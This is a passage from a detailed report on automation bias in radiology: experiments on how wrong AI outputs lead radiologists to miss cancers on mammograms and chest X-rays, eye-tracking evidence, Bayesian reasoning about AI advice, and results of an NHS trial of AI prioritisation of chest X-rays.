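| Cancer, no mark (9 women) | 21% | 46% |
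| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no mark (18) | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations were partly right. Even without CAD, readers recognised fewer than half of the unmarked cancers, and experienced judges later thought that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recognised 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it, so most of the gap remains.

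The two groups had different readers, though, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with CAD but only 6 of the 19 without. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including about 9 points fewer of those whose cancers CAD had marked correctly. If that 9-point gap reflects a general tendency to recall less, the missing mark would account for 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers. This correction is rough, but 25 points is probably too high an estimate of the missing mark's effect.

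In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images and deciding what to do next. A sham AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would learn to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
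|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw an AI suggestion on every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the 12 mammograms without one. If those 12 were harder to read than the others, the AI didn't cause the whole gap. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because some of the suggestions were too high, and the inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow those.

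Comparing the three groups is more informative, because they all rated the same mammograms. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. Thomas Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that the team had expected an effect on less experienced radiologists but was surprised to find one in the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job. In the Korean study, experience made no clear difference.

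### Ten readers in Nottingham

Unlike the earlier mammography studies, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Nottingham, combined real AI software, eye tracking, and a comparison of the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial product. The software marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 and showed the score.

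The researchers chose cases on which the AI often failed. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 alone, and only 5 or 6 with the AI.

On the 14 false alarms, however, the readers did better with the AI. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared 3 of these women without the AI and 5 or 6 with it. Both changes are statistically significant.

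Both results could also be explained by readers becoming less willing to recall anybody by the second reading, which was always the one with AI. Such readers would miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The 26 cancers that the software marked correctly could help separate this explanation from deference to the software. A general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity on those cancers too, while deference would have raised it.

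The eye tracker recorded fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the team's interpretation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and gave false marks a "quicker, more superficial review". Correct AI output did not change how they looked at the images.

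These differences are tiny. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers took about 25 seconds over a case without marks. Over that time, the drop in the fixation rate is less than one fixation. It could explain the loss of four or five cancers per reader only if the skipped fixation was often the one that would have landed on the tumour. It seems more likely that in many cases readers looked at the tumour and judged it differently, as radiologists do with many of the nodules they miss on chest X-rays.

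Three of the experiments can be used to compare readers who got a wrong "normal" from the AI with readers who had no AI. The Brown figures in the table are from the session in which the result was kept and no boxes were shown.

| | Image | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI | Points lost | Share of finds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 97.3% | 67.0% | 30.3 | 31% |
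| Taib and colleagues | Mammogram | 71% | 39% | 32 | 45% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Mammogram | 46% | 21% | 25 | 54% |

The loss in percentage points is similar in all three studies. As a share of the cancers that readers would have found alone, the loss is larger where the cancers were harder to find. This supports the Brown team's belief that a wrong AI result is less likely to make readers miss obvious cancers than doubtful ones, but three studies with different images, software and readers are weak evidence.

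Having readers judge the images before they see the AI output may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a 2026 mammography experiment in which readers followed deliberately wrong output in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they judged the images before seeing it, they then gave up a correct answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Among the least experienced readers, the two rates were 41.7% and 38.3%.

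### Why false alarms misled readers at Brown but not in Nottingham

In both mammography studies that compared reading with and without the software, wrong output misled readers mainly when it failed to mark a cancer. But in the Brown study, a false "Abnormal" misled readers at least as much as a false "Normal". How useful each kind of output was partly explains the difference.

The CAD program that Alberdi and colleagues tested averaged two marks per case, and most of the women it marked had no cancer. Readers who had worked with it knew that a mark meant little and that the absence of marks was a good sign. Each of the three sets of mammograms in the original trial had 6 to 11 unmarked healthy women but only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had 18 unmarked healthy women and 9 unmarked cancers, so the absence of marks was a much less reliable sign, but the researchers had not told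 anyone this.

Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and five of those ten thought the CAD marks had been more useful than in the original trial because fewer marks were distracting. They had noticed that there were fewer marks, but not that this was partly because CAD was missing more cancers.

In the study at Brown, the sham AI's two labels were about equally reliable. Of the 49 images it called abnormal, 41 (84%) showed a cancer. Of the 41 it called normal, 37 (90%) did not. A radiologist who had worked this out would have had almost as much reason to follow one label as the other.

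The task at Brown also made it easy to agree with a false alarm. The radiologists only had to recommend a CT scan, and the experimenter had described the patients as smokers aged 55 to 75. Even without AI, they wanted a scan for half of the eight healthy patients, so many radiologists already had doubts about these X-rays. In two of the three AI sessions, the AI also didn't mark the spot it had flagged, so the radiologists couldn't inspect it and rule it out. The missing mark can't be the whole reason, though, because 80.5% of the readings were still false positives when the AI drew a box.

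In Nottingham, the software gave some of its false alarms low scores. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software made three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. The researchers counted this as a false positive of the AI because the score had reached the threshold for a mark. A reader who sees "35 out of 100" may well take it as reassurance. If so, the readers who cleared this woman were following the software's low score rather than overruling it, much as they followed the missing marks on the cancers.

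That would make the Nottingham results less asymmetric than they look. It also means that "readers are good at rejecting false alarms" is too generous a summary. A typical reader with AI still recalled 8 or 9 of the 14 healthy women the software marked.

Routine chest X-rays resemble screening mammograms more than they resemble the Brown test set, because cancer is rare and most of the AI's marks are false. This suggests that a wrong "normal" is the more dangerous error in a hospital, although the only controlled experiment on chest X-rays found that both errors misled radiologists about equally.

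### How much must readers gain on the other cancers?

An AI aid can lead radiologists to miss some of the cancers it overlooks and still raise the total number they find. Suppose 1,000 people with lung cancer each have a chest X-ray, and the AI calls 100 of the X-rays normal. If radiologists respond as they did at Brown, they would find about 97 of those 100 cancers without AI and 67 with it. The 30 additional misses would lower their overall sensitivity by 3.0 percentage points. To make up for that, they would have to find 30 more cancers among the other 900 people, a gain of about 3.4 points on the cancers the AI marks correctly.

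In general, the gain they need to offset the loss is the loss multiplied by the share of cancers the AI misses, divided by the share it finds. The table shows this gain for the largest and smallest losses at Brown, which were 30.3 points without boxes and 18.0 points with them.

| Cancers the AI misses | Gain needed if readers lose 18.0 points | Gain needed if readers lose 30.3 points |
|---|---|---|
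| 5% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 13.0 |

The gain radiologists need to offset this loss grows faster than the AI's miss rate, because every extra cancer the AI misses adds to the loss and leaves fewer cancers on which to recover it. In the British comparison of seven commercial products on chest X-rays requested by GPs, the best product found 77.8% of the lung cancers. With that product and a loss of 30.3 points on the cancers it missed, radiologists would need to gain about 8.6 points on the cancers it found. With the worst product, which found 20.8%, they would need to gain more than 100 points, which is impossible.

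A loss of 30.3 points is probably an overestimate for real products, because it assumes that radiologists would have found almost all the cancers the software misses. If they would have found only half, and missed 45% of those when using the software, as in Nottingham, the loss would be about 22 points. The required gain with the best product would then be a little over 6 points.

Such gains are achievable. In the Korean experiment, readers' sensitivity rose by 10 points with the good aid, even after counting any cancers they missed because the AI had called the X-ray normal. The calculation leaves out false positives, which could make an aid not worth using even if it passes this test.

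Even if the AI broke even, it would lead radiologists to leave cancers unreported in 30 patients and to find cancers in 30 others. An average can hide both groups, as well as differences between readers.

Something like this may have happened in the British CAD trial, which found no significant effect on sensitivity overall. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial, ranking its 60 cancers by how many readers had missed each one without CAD and its 50 readers by how well they had told cancers from healthy cases. CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 most difficult cancers by 14.5 points.

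CAD had missed most of the difficult cancers, so the best readers had the most correct detections to lose on those cases. The result is exploratory and depends on six readers. Readers who score highest in one test also tend to score slightly lower in the next, whatever software they use. Povyakalo and colleagues don't think this affected their results much, but their explanation needs to be tested on new readers.

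*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, summarises the largest trial of AI in mammography, the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with the usual reading by two people. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Some of the radiologists may well have deferred to the software wrongly, but the gains outweighed any such errors.

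### From the experiments to a hospital worklist

The 33.0% miss rate from Brown applies only to cancers that the AI missed, which are rare in practice. If 1,000 X-rays ordered by GPs include ten cancers and the AI misses one, a 30.3-point rise in the radiologists' miss rate means 0.3 extra misses per 1,000 X-rays, or about one in 3,300. A department that reports tens of thousands of these X-rays a year would still miss cancer in several more patients.

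Radiologists might follow wrong advice at a quite different rate in a hospital. Sánchez points out that the AI in the Dratsch experiment was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and that nobody's treatment depended on the answers. He concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it would mislead them in routine screening. He is equally cautious about the Nottingham result because the test set was small and full of the software's mistakes.

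It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in Nottingham, and a reader who notices several mistakes in an afternoon may become suspicious of the rest. In a hospital, wrong "normal" labels are so rare that the same reader would have good reason to be less vigilant. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worries that experienced radiologists who are used to AI performing well may not notice if its performance changes after an update to the software or the X-ray machine. The Nottingham readers had too little experience with AI to have formed that expectation.

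Other features of the experiments probably made deference more likely than it would be in a hospital. The Brown radiologists saw one frontal view of each patient, with no symptoms, no earlier X-rays and no colleague to ask. A GP's note about coughing blood could persuade a radiologist to keep suspecting cancer even when the software calls the X-ray normal. However, the radiologists often read the X-rays on days set aside for research or administration, so they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift.

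Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison in which mammography readers' accuracy in a test with many cancers was only weakly related to their accuracy at work. Alberdi and colleagues' two groups read the same set, so a high proportion of cancers cannot explain the difference between them, but it could change how strongly either group reacted to a missing mark.

Only data from routine work can provide the actual rate, and they are slow to collect. If the AI misses one cancer in every 1,000 X-rays requested by GPs, researchers would need about 100,000 X-rays to find 100 cancers that the AI missed, and radiologists would have to read some of those X-rays without the AI output.

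## Why do radiologists follow some AI advice and dismiss the rest?

A wrong "normal" label from the software may lead a radiologist to miss a cancer in two ways. The radiologist may search the image less carefully and never look at the tumour, or may look at it as usual, suspect something, and then decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, illustrate both with invented mammography cases. In one, a radiologist in a busy session quickly signs off a mammogram on which the AI found nothing, and overlooks a small tumour. In the other, a radiologist worries about the edge of a lesion but drops the concern after seeing that the AI gave the lesion a low score.

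Eye tracking can help to show whether extra misses with AI occur because radiologists search less or because they judge what they see differently. If they search less, their gaze should cover less of the image and reach the tumour later or not at all, so the extra misses should be search errors. If their judgement changes, their gaze should rest on the tumour about as long as before, or longer, and the extra misses should be decision errors. Making radiologists look for longer would help only in the first case.

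### What the eye trackers recorded

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study at Jichi Medical University in Japan. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The team simulated an AI aid by drawing boxes on the images. Of the 120 lesions, 96 had a box in the right place, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box only in the wrong place. Another 12 boxes were on healthy images. The team told the radiologists that the software had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

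When the boxes marked lesions correctly, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without boxes. But they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, so they did not simply look at the box and move on. They always read the images with boxes first, and without boxes at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time may come from getting used to the set-up. The reading order can't easily explain why they looked at the lesions sooner with boxes, since a second viewing should, if anything, make a lesion easier to find.

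The lesions without a correct box are a better test of deference. The table shows how many of them the radiologists found with and without the boxes. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| | Correct box (96 lesions) | No box (12 lesions) | Box only in the wrong place (12 lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 → 80 | 7 → 8 | 7 → 9 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79 → 95 | 8 → 2 | 8 → 0 |
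| Radiologist 3 | 61 → 82 | 5 → 7 | 6 → 6 |

Radiologist 2's detection rate for lesions that the simulated AI left unboxed fell from 66.7% when reading without boxes to 16.7% with them, while the other two radiologists did not get worse. Of all 24 lesions that the AI missed, Radiologist 2 found 16 without boxes and only 2 with them. The order of the sessions can't explain this, because Radiologist 2's answers moved towards the AI's output in every group of images, including the healthy ones. With the boxes, this radiologist's sensitivity was 80.8% and specificity 81.7%, almost exactly the same as the AI's. Those totals alone would look like an improvement, because specificity was 63.3% without the boxes.

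The results for the other two are harder to interpret. Both called more healthy images abnormal in the session with boxes, mostly images that had no box. They may have been more willing to report abnormalities of any kind in their first session, which would have helped them find unmarked lesions and could hide some deference to the AI.

The preprint of the study, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), also gives gaze measurements for the unmarked images. Its column labels seem to be the wrong way round, because the figures for correctly marked lesions match the main results only if the two sessions are swapped. With the labels swapped, Radiologist 2 seems to have searched healthy images with no box less when using the AI, taking a median of 4.1 seconds with it and 16.8 without it. On unmarked images that did contain a lesion, the same radiologist took longer with the AI, 11.7 seconds compared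 with 5.0, and looked at more of the lungs.

Radiologist 2 could not have known from the display which of the unmarked images contained a lesion. The extra seconds suggest that this radiologist often noticed something, thought about it, and sided with the AI. Such changed judgements may account for more of the missed lesions than the quick reading of healthy images does. However, the gaze figures for unmarked lesions come from one person reading eight images, and they do not measure how long the radiologist looked at the lesion itself.

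A larger mammography study from the Netherlands found that readers searched less widely with AI. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, first without AI and later with it. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

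Jessie Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), reports that the radiologists took 20.1 seconds instead of 25.1 on mammograms that the AI rated low risk, and 47.2 seconds instead of 36.7 on those it rated medium-high. None of the 75 cancers had a low-risk rating, so saving time on low-risk images did no harm in this experiment, but the study also couldn't test what happens when the AI clearly misses a cancer.

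Four cancers had an intermediate rating. The 12 radiologists recognised them in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it, a difference too small to mean much. One of these cancers was an ill-defined mass in a 50-year-old woman. Eight radiologists recalled her for further tests without AI, but only four did with it. Across all the cancers the radiologists missed, the misses with AI were slightly more often decision errors and less often recognition errors, which may be due to chance.

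AI that fills in the report could reduce searching more than AI that marks the image, because the radiologist starts with an answer on the form. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-filled reports with six trainee radiologists and two medical students at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. The participants reported 35 chest X-rays from intensive care three times, first in free text, then on a blank template, and finally on a template that AI had filled in. The template covered findings such as fluid and an enlarged heart, but not nodules.

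The four least experienced readers looked at each X-ray for 28.4 seconds when writing free text, 16.5 seconds with a blank template and 8.8 seconds with a template the AI had filled in. The more experienced readers' times hardly changed, at 8.1, 6.1 and 6.5 seconds. The beginners' shorter times are consistent with less searching, but they had already seen the same X-rays twice before the AI session, and the difference between the blank and filled-in templates was not statistically significant. With either template, readers also tended to look less at the top of the lungs, because the template had no question about that area. The area is a known blind spot, so a template without a question about nodules could cause misses even if all the AI's answers were correct.

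Both explanations therefore have some support. Readers spend less time on images that the AI marks as clear, and the tiny drop in fixations in the Nottingham mammography study is consistent with this. But the only gaze data on chest lesions that the AI missed suggest that a reader can search long enough and still defer to the AI. More careful searching would not have been enough for such a reader, who also needed to know how reliably the absence of an AI mark indicates that there is no lesion.

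### How much should a missing mark count?

Probability theory gives an exact answer. It is easiest to work with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A 20% chance of cancer is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes one multiplication:

odds after seeing the AI output = odds before × likelihood ratio

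The likelihood ratio of an AI output is the probability of that output if the patient has cancer, divided by its probability if the patient does not. The output raises the estimated probability of cancer if the ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint patch near the collarbone and, given the image and the patient's cough, puts the chance of cancer at 20%. The AI, which is the invented product from the first section set to its low threshold, has not marked the patch. At that threshold, it leaves 5% of cancers and 80% of cancer-free images unmarked, so the likelihood ratio of a missing mark is 5% divided by 80%, or 1/16. This lowers the odds of cancer from 1:4 to 1:64, a chance of about 1.5%. A radiologist who recommends a CT scan only when the chance is above 5% would not recommend one for this patient.

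The calculation is correct only if the AI is as likely to mark a faint cancer as an obvious one. The 5% miss rate is an average over all cancers, including large ones that the software almost never misses. Suppose it leaves unmarked 40% of cancers as faint as this patch and 80% of harmless patches that look similar. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2, the odds are 1 to 8, and the chance of cancer is 11%, which is high enough that the patient should have the scan.

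The first calculation counts the patch's faintness twice. The radiologist had already taken it into account when settling on 20% instead of, say, 70%, and it is probably also why the software did not mark the patch. Multiplying by 1/16 wrongly treats the missing mark as independent evidence. Double counting can also overstate the chance of cancer. A rib crossing a blood vessel can look like a nodule, and if the radiologist and the software both flag it for that reason, their agreement is weaker evidence of cancer than it seems.

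AI and human readers tend to find the same images difficult. For another experiment in her thesis, Gommers chose many mammograms on which the AI did badly. On the 48 images where it gave a cancer a low score or a healthy breast a high one, nine radiologists working without AI had an accuracy of 0.38, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, because the healthy breasts tended to look more suspicious to them than the cancers.

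The radiologists' accuracy on these images fell to 0.21 when the AI output was on the screen from the start. On the other 102 images, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. The results were similar when the radiologists saw the AI's overall rating at once but had to click a button to see its marks.

### How radiologists depart from the ideal

A radiologist who applied Bayes' rule with correct likelihood ratios would, on average, do at least as well with AI as without it, because even uninformative advice would have a ratio of 1 and change nothing. Radiologists who do worse with AI must therefore be combining the evidence incorrectly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the largest experiment on this question, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists make this mistake.

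In one experiment, 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that report images remotely for American hospitals, read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They read some images with AI, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality, and the radiologists gave their own probabilities with a slider. Some read the same patients with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's estimates before and after the advice. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as a stand-in for the truth.

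The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas giving them the clinical history did. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. They became more accurate when its predictions were highly certain and less accurate when they were uncertain. The advice also helped when the radiologists themselves were uncertain, but made them less accurate when they were confident.

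To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a model with two weights, one for the AI's evidence and one for the radiologist's own. A weight of 1 means the evidence is weighted correctly, and a weight of 1/2 means its likelihood ratio is replaced by the square root. They define automation bias as giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own, and automation neglect as giving it less. This definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one. The model also allows for double counting, in which the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

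The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both automation neglect and double counting. The patient with the faint patch shows how the two can occur together. A radiologist who double-counts but gives the AI half weight would multiply the odds by 1/4 instead of 1/16, which gives odds of 1 to 16, or a chance of about 6%. The correct figure is 11%, so this radiologist gives the missing mark too much influence on this image despite giving the AI too little weight in general. The two errors partly cancel out here, and the estimate is just high enough for the patient to get the scan.

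Underweighting the AI's advice and double counting evidence don't cancel out when the AI has detected something the radiologist has missed. The advice is then mostly new evidence, and halving its weight discards much of it. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight can only reduce its benefit. Double counting, however, can make a radiologist less accurate with AI than without it.

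This also makes the result compatible with the Brown experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong labels on cancers they had recognised without AI. The Brown experiment measured deference only on images where the AI was wrong, while the model's weights describe all the images together. A radiologist can reject too much of the AI's good advice and still accept some of its bad advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the larger study, described both problems to Orenstein and said radiologists working with AI often do worse than expected. He would prefer to divide the work between radiologists and AI.

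The experiment was large enough to make the finding fairly convincing, but it was not a study of lung cancer. The main analysis covers two broad groups of abnormalities, and a panel's opinion about a faint nodule can be wrong where a biopsy would reveal the error. The radiologists also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage. They may give a different weight to a label of only "normal", which leaves that information out.

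The Aachen results also fit automation neglect. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement with a panel of experts, the AI scored 0.81 and the readers who started from its answers scored 0.71, so they must have changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers had told them the software was a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it.

In a Swedish mammography experiment, radiologists withdrew weak suspicions more readily than strong ones when they used AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists assess mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it. The two radiologists who shared the first reader's role withdrew 64 of the 215 suspicions (30%) they had rated as weak, but only 2 of the 106 they had rated as strong.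 The second reader withdrew 97 of 201 weak suspicions (48%).

This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since the same advice should change a doubtful verdict more often than a confident one. Most of the withdrawn suspicions were false alarms, but 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second's were cancers. After the readers had discussed their results, sensitivity was 75% with AI and 81% without it, while specificity was 86% with AI and 67% without it. With AI, both figures were closer to the AI's own sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96%.

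This pattern is worrying for early lung cancer. A small nodule seldom makes a radiologist strongly suspicious, so it is the kind of finding a radiologist is most likely to dismiss because the software didn't mark it. It is also the kind the software is most likely to miss.

### Experience is a poor guide

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that the effect of AI varied widely among them. Years of experience were a poor predictor of who would benefit. Matsumoto and colleagues cite this study as one reason to pay attention to differences between radiologists.

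Other studies have found a clear effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI mark. The three trainees rated the falsely marked places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced specialists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

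The two results may differ because the studies compared different groups. The trainees had spent a year or less in neuroradiology, whereas few practising radiologists are beginners. Readers might become much harder to mislead between their first and tenth years of experience, but no harder over the next ten. The very experienced mammography readers in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong advice better than beginners, but still followed it more often than not. Hospitals therefore have some reason to worry more about trainees, but little basis for assuming that senior radiologists will resist wrong advice.

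The trainees also gained the most from the AI. Their sensitivity for aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, while the specialists' sensitivity was already above 90%. A trainee who ignored the software would have avoided its false alarms but missed almost a third of the aneurysms.

Readers can also follow advice they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to recommend a follow-up after an AI warning, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. A reader who thinks both ways will defer to the AI whether it raises a false alarm or misses an aneurysm.

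### Why readers dismiss warnings

When disease is rare, most warnings are false, even if the software is good. Radiologists who dismissed every mark from the invented product at its low threshold would therefore usually be right. But an X-ray with a mark is still more than 70 times as likely to show cancer as one without, so a mark can deserve a careful look even if 95% of marks are false.

Radiologists seem to adjust to how common disease is without anyone telling them. In the Swedish experiment, they found 81% of the cancers without AI, while the radiologists who originally read the same mammograms in routine screening found 61%. Specificity was 67% in the experiment and 98% in screening. The two groups were different people, but a gap this large suggests that readers who see many cancers become more willing to call an image abnormal. Readers who see mostly false alarms probably do the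 opposite and take each mark less seriously.

Radiologists also get misleading feedback about the marks. If a radiologist acts on a false alarm, the CT scan shows within weeks that the software was wrong. But if the radiologist dismisses a correct warning, the patient gets a normal report, and the cancer may be found months later in another department. Until then, the warning looks like another false alarm, and the radiologist may never learn that it was correct. Someone who learned only from such cases would think the software was worse than it is.

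The idea that false alarms wear down trust is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. None of these experiments varied the number of false alarms while keeping the correct marks the same, so they can't show how many it takes before radiologists start to ignore correct marks. Radiologists in routine practice do report some flagged cancers as normal, but they may do so for reasons other than lost trust.

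The Jichi study suggests that false alarms only partly explain why radiologists dismiss AI advice. Four out of five of the software's boxes were in the right place, yet Radiologists 1 and 3 gave the wrong answer on 16 and 14 of the 96 correctly marked lesions. They knew the software's sensitivity and specificity, but not that two-thirds of the images contained a lesion. In a hospital, most warnings from such software would be false. They may have carried over a habit of doubting warnings from their hospital work, which did not suit the experiment, or they may have trusted their own eyes more than the box, as automation neglect would predict.

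Checking a mark is also much easier than checking that an unmarked X-ray is clear. A radiologist who recognises a nipple or the end of a rib at the marked spot can reject the mark in a few seconds. Checking an unmarked X-ray means searching all of it, which is the work the software was supposed to save. In the Dutch study, radiologists spent about ten seconds more on mammograms with a medium-high rating and five seconds less on those with a low one. A busy radiologist can therefore examine and reject most of the AI's warnings, and feel appropriately sceptical of it, while accepting nearly all of its negative results.

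## What happened when AI entered routine chest X-ray reporting?

LungIMPACT, Woznitza and colleagues' trial at five NHS trusts in England, is the most detailed record of what happens to patients when radiologists use an AI aid in routine work. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the hospitals took 97,731 chest X-rays of adults at their GPs' request. The team excluded 4,405 because of data problems or failed randomisation, leaving 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 people. More than half came from Leicester. The team ran every image through qXR, Qure.ai's software for detecting 29 kinds of finding.

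The trial randomised days rather than patients. Readers saw the software's marks every day, but the software sent notifications to the worklist on only about half of the weekdays at each site. With this design, the hospitals didn't need each patient's consent. Notices in the X-ray departments explained how to opt out, and one person opted out. The team then followed all patients' hospital records until 5 June 2025.

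### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan requested in the X-ray report | 6 days | 7 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

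Prioritisation brought the typical report forward by almost 13 hours, a difference too large to be due to chance in so many X-rays. None of the other differences was statistically significant, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis was similar in the two groups.

The 53-day wait for a CT scan is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because it covers all 13,347 people who had a CT scan at any point after the X-ray, including many who had it months later for an unrelated problem. Only 2,766 of the scans took place within 14 days, and the team found from the records that the trial X-ray had not prompted any of the later ones. The waits of six and seven days for scans that the X-ray report had requested are therefore more informative.

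Even if the whole 13-hour saving had carried through to diagnosis, it would have shortened the 46-day wait by about 1%, and the trial was too small to detect that. The 95% confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or from roughly eight days shorter to seven days longer for a typical patient. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a benefit of a few days is still possible.

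The researchers had hoped for ten days or more because of an earlier trial by some of the same team, in which a radiographer reported each X-ray immediately and could send the patient straight for a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although only 49 patients had cancer. In LungIMPACT, a typical report came more than a day after the X-ray, even with prioritisation. By then the patient had gone home, and somebody had to contact them, find a scanner slot and arrange a clinic appointment. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting," Nick Woznitza said in the announcement by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial.

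Few patients in either group had a CT scan as quickly as NHS guidance recommends. The scan took place on the same day for 88 patients with prioritisation and 84 without, and within the 72-hour limit for 241 and 236 respectively.

The software also moved many X-rays to the front of the queue. The published counts imply that it marked an opacity (an area of lung that looks too white) on at least a fifth of all the X-rays, and other findings could also trigger a notification. Only 0.6% of the X-rays were from people later diagnosed with lung cancer. Each of those patients benefits less when one X-ray in five is moved to the front than if only one in a hundred were.

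Hospitals that reorganised their services when they introduced AI have reported shorter waits. Woznitza and colleagues cite an English trust where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days, and a Scottish service where the average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days. But the Scottish service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the system, so the software's own effect is unknown. The service's costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray.

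Kettering General Hospital says some patients can now have an X-ray and a CT scan, and have both reports finished, before they go home. A consultant radiographer there told the BBC, as reported by NDTV, that without AI these steps might have been days apart. The hospital has used AI on 62,661 chest X-rays since November 2024, according to Sakshi's *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!*, but neither article compares waiting times before and after AI was introduced. The earlier trial achieved same-day scans without AI, so the change in Kettering may be due as much to how the hospital books its scanner as to AI.

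### Both groups had the marks

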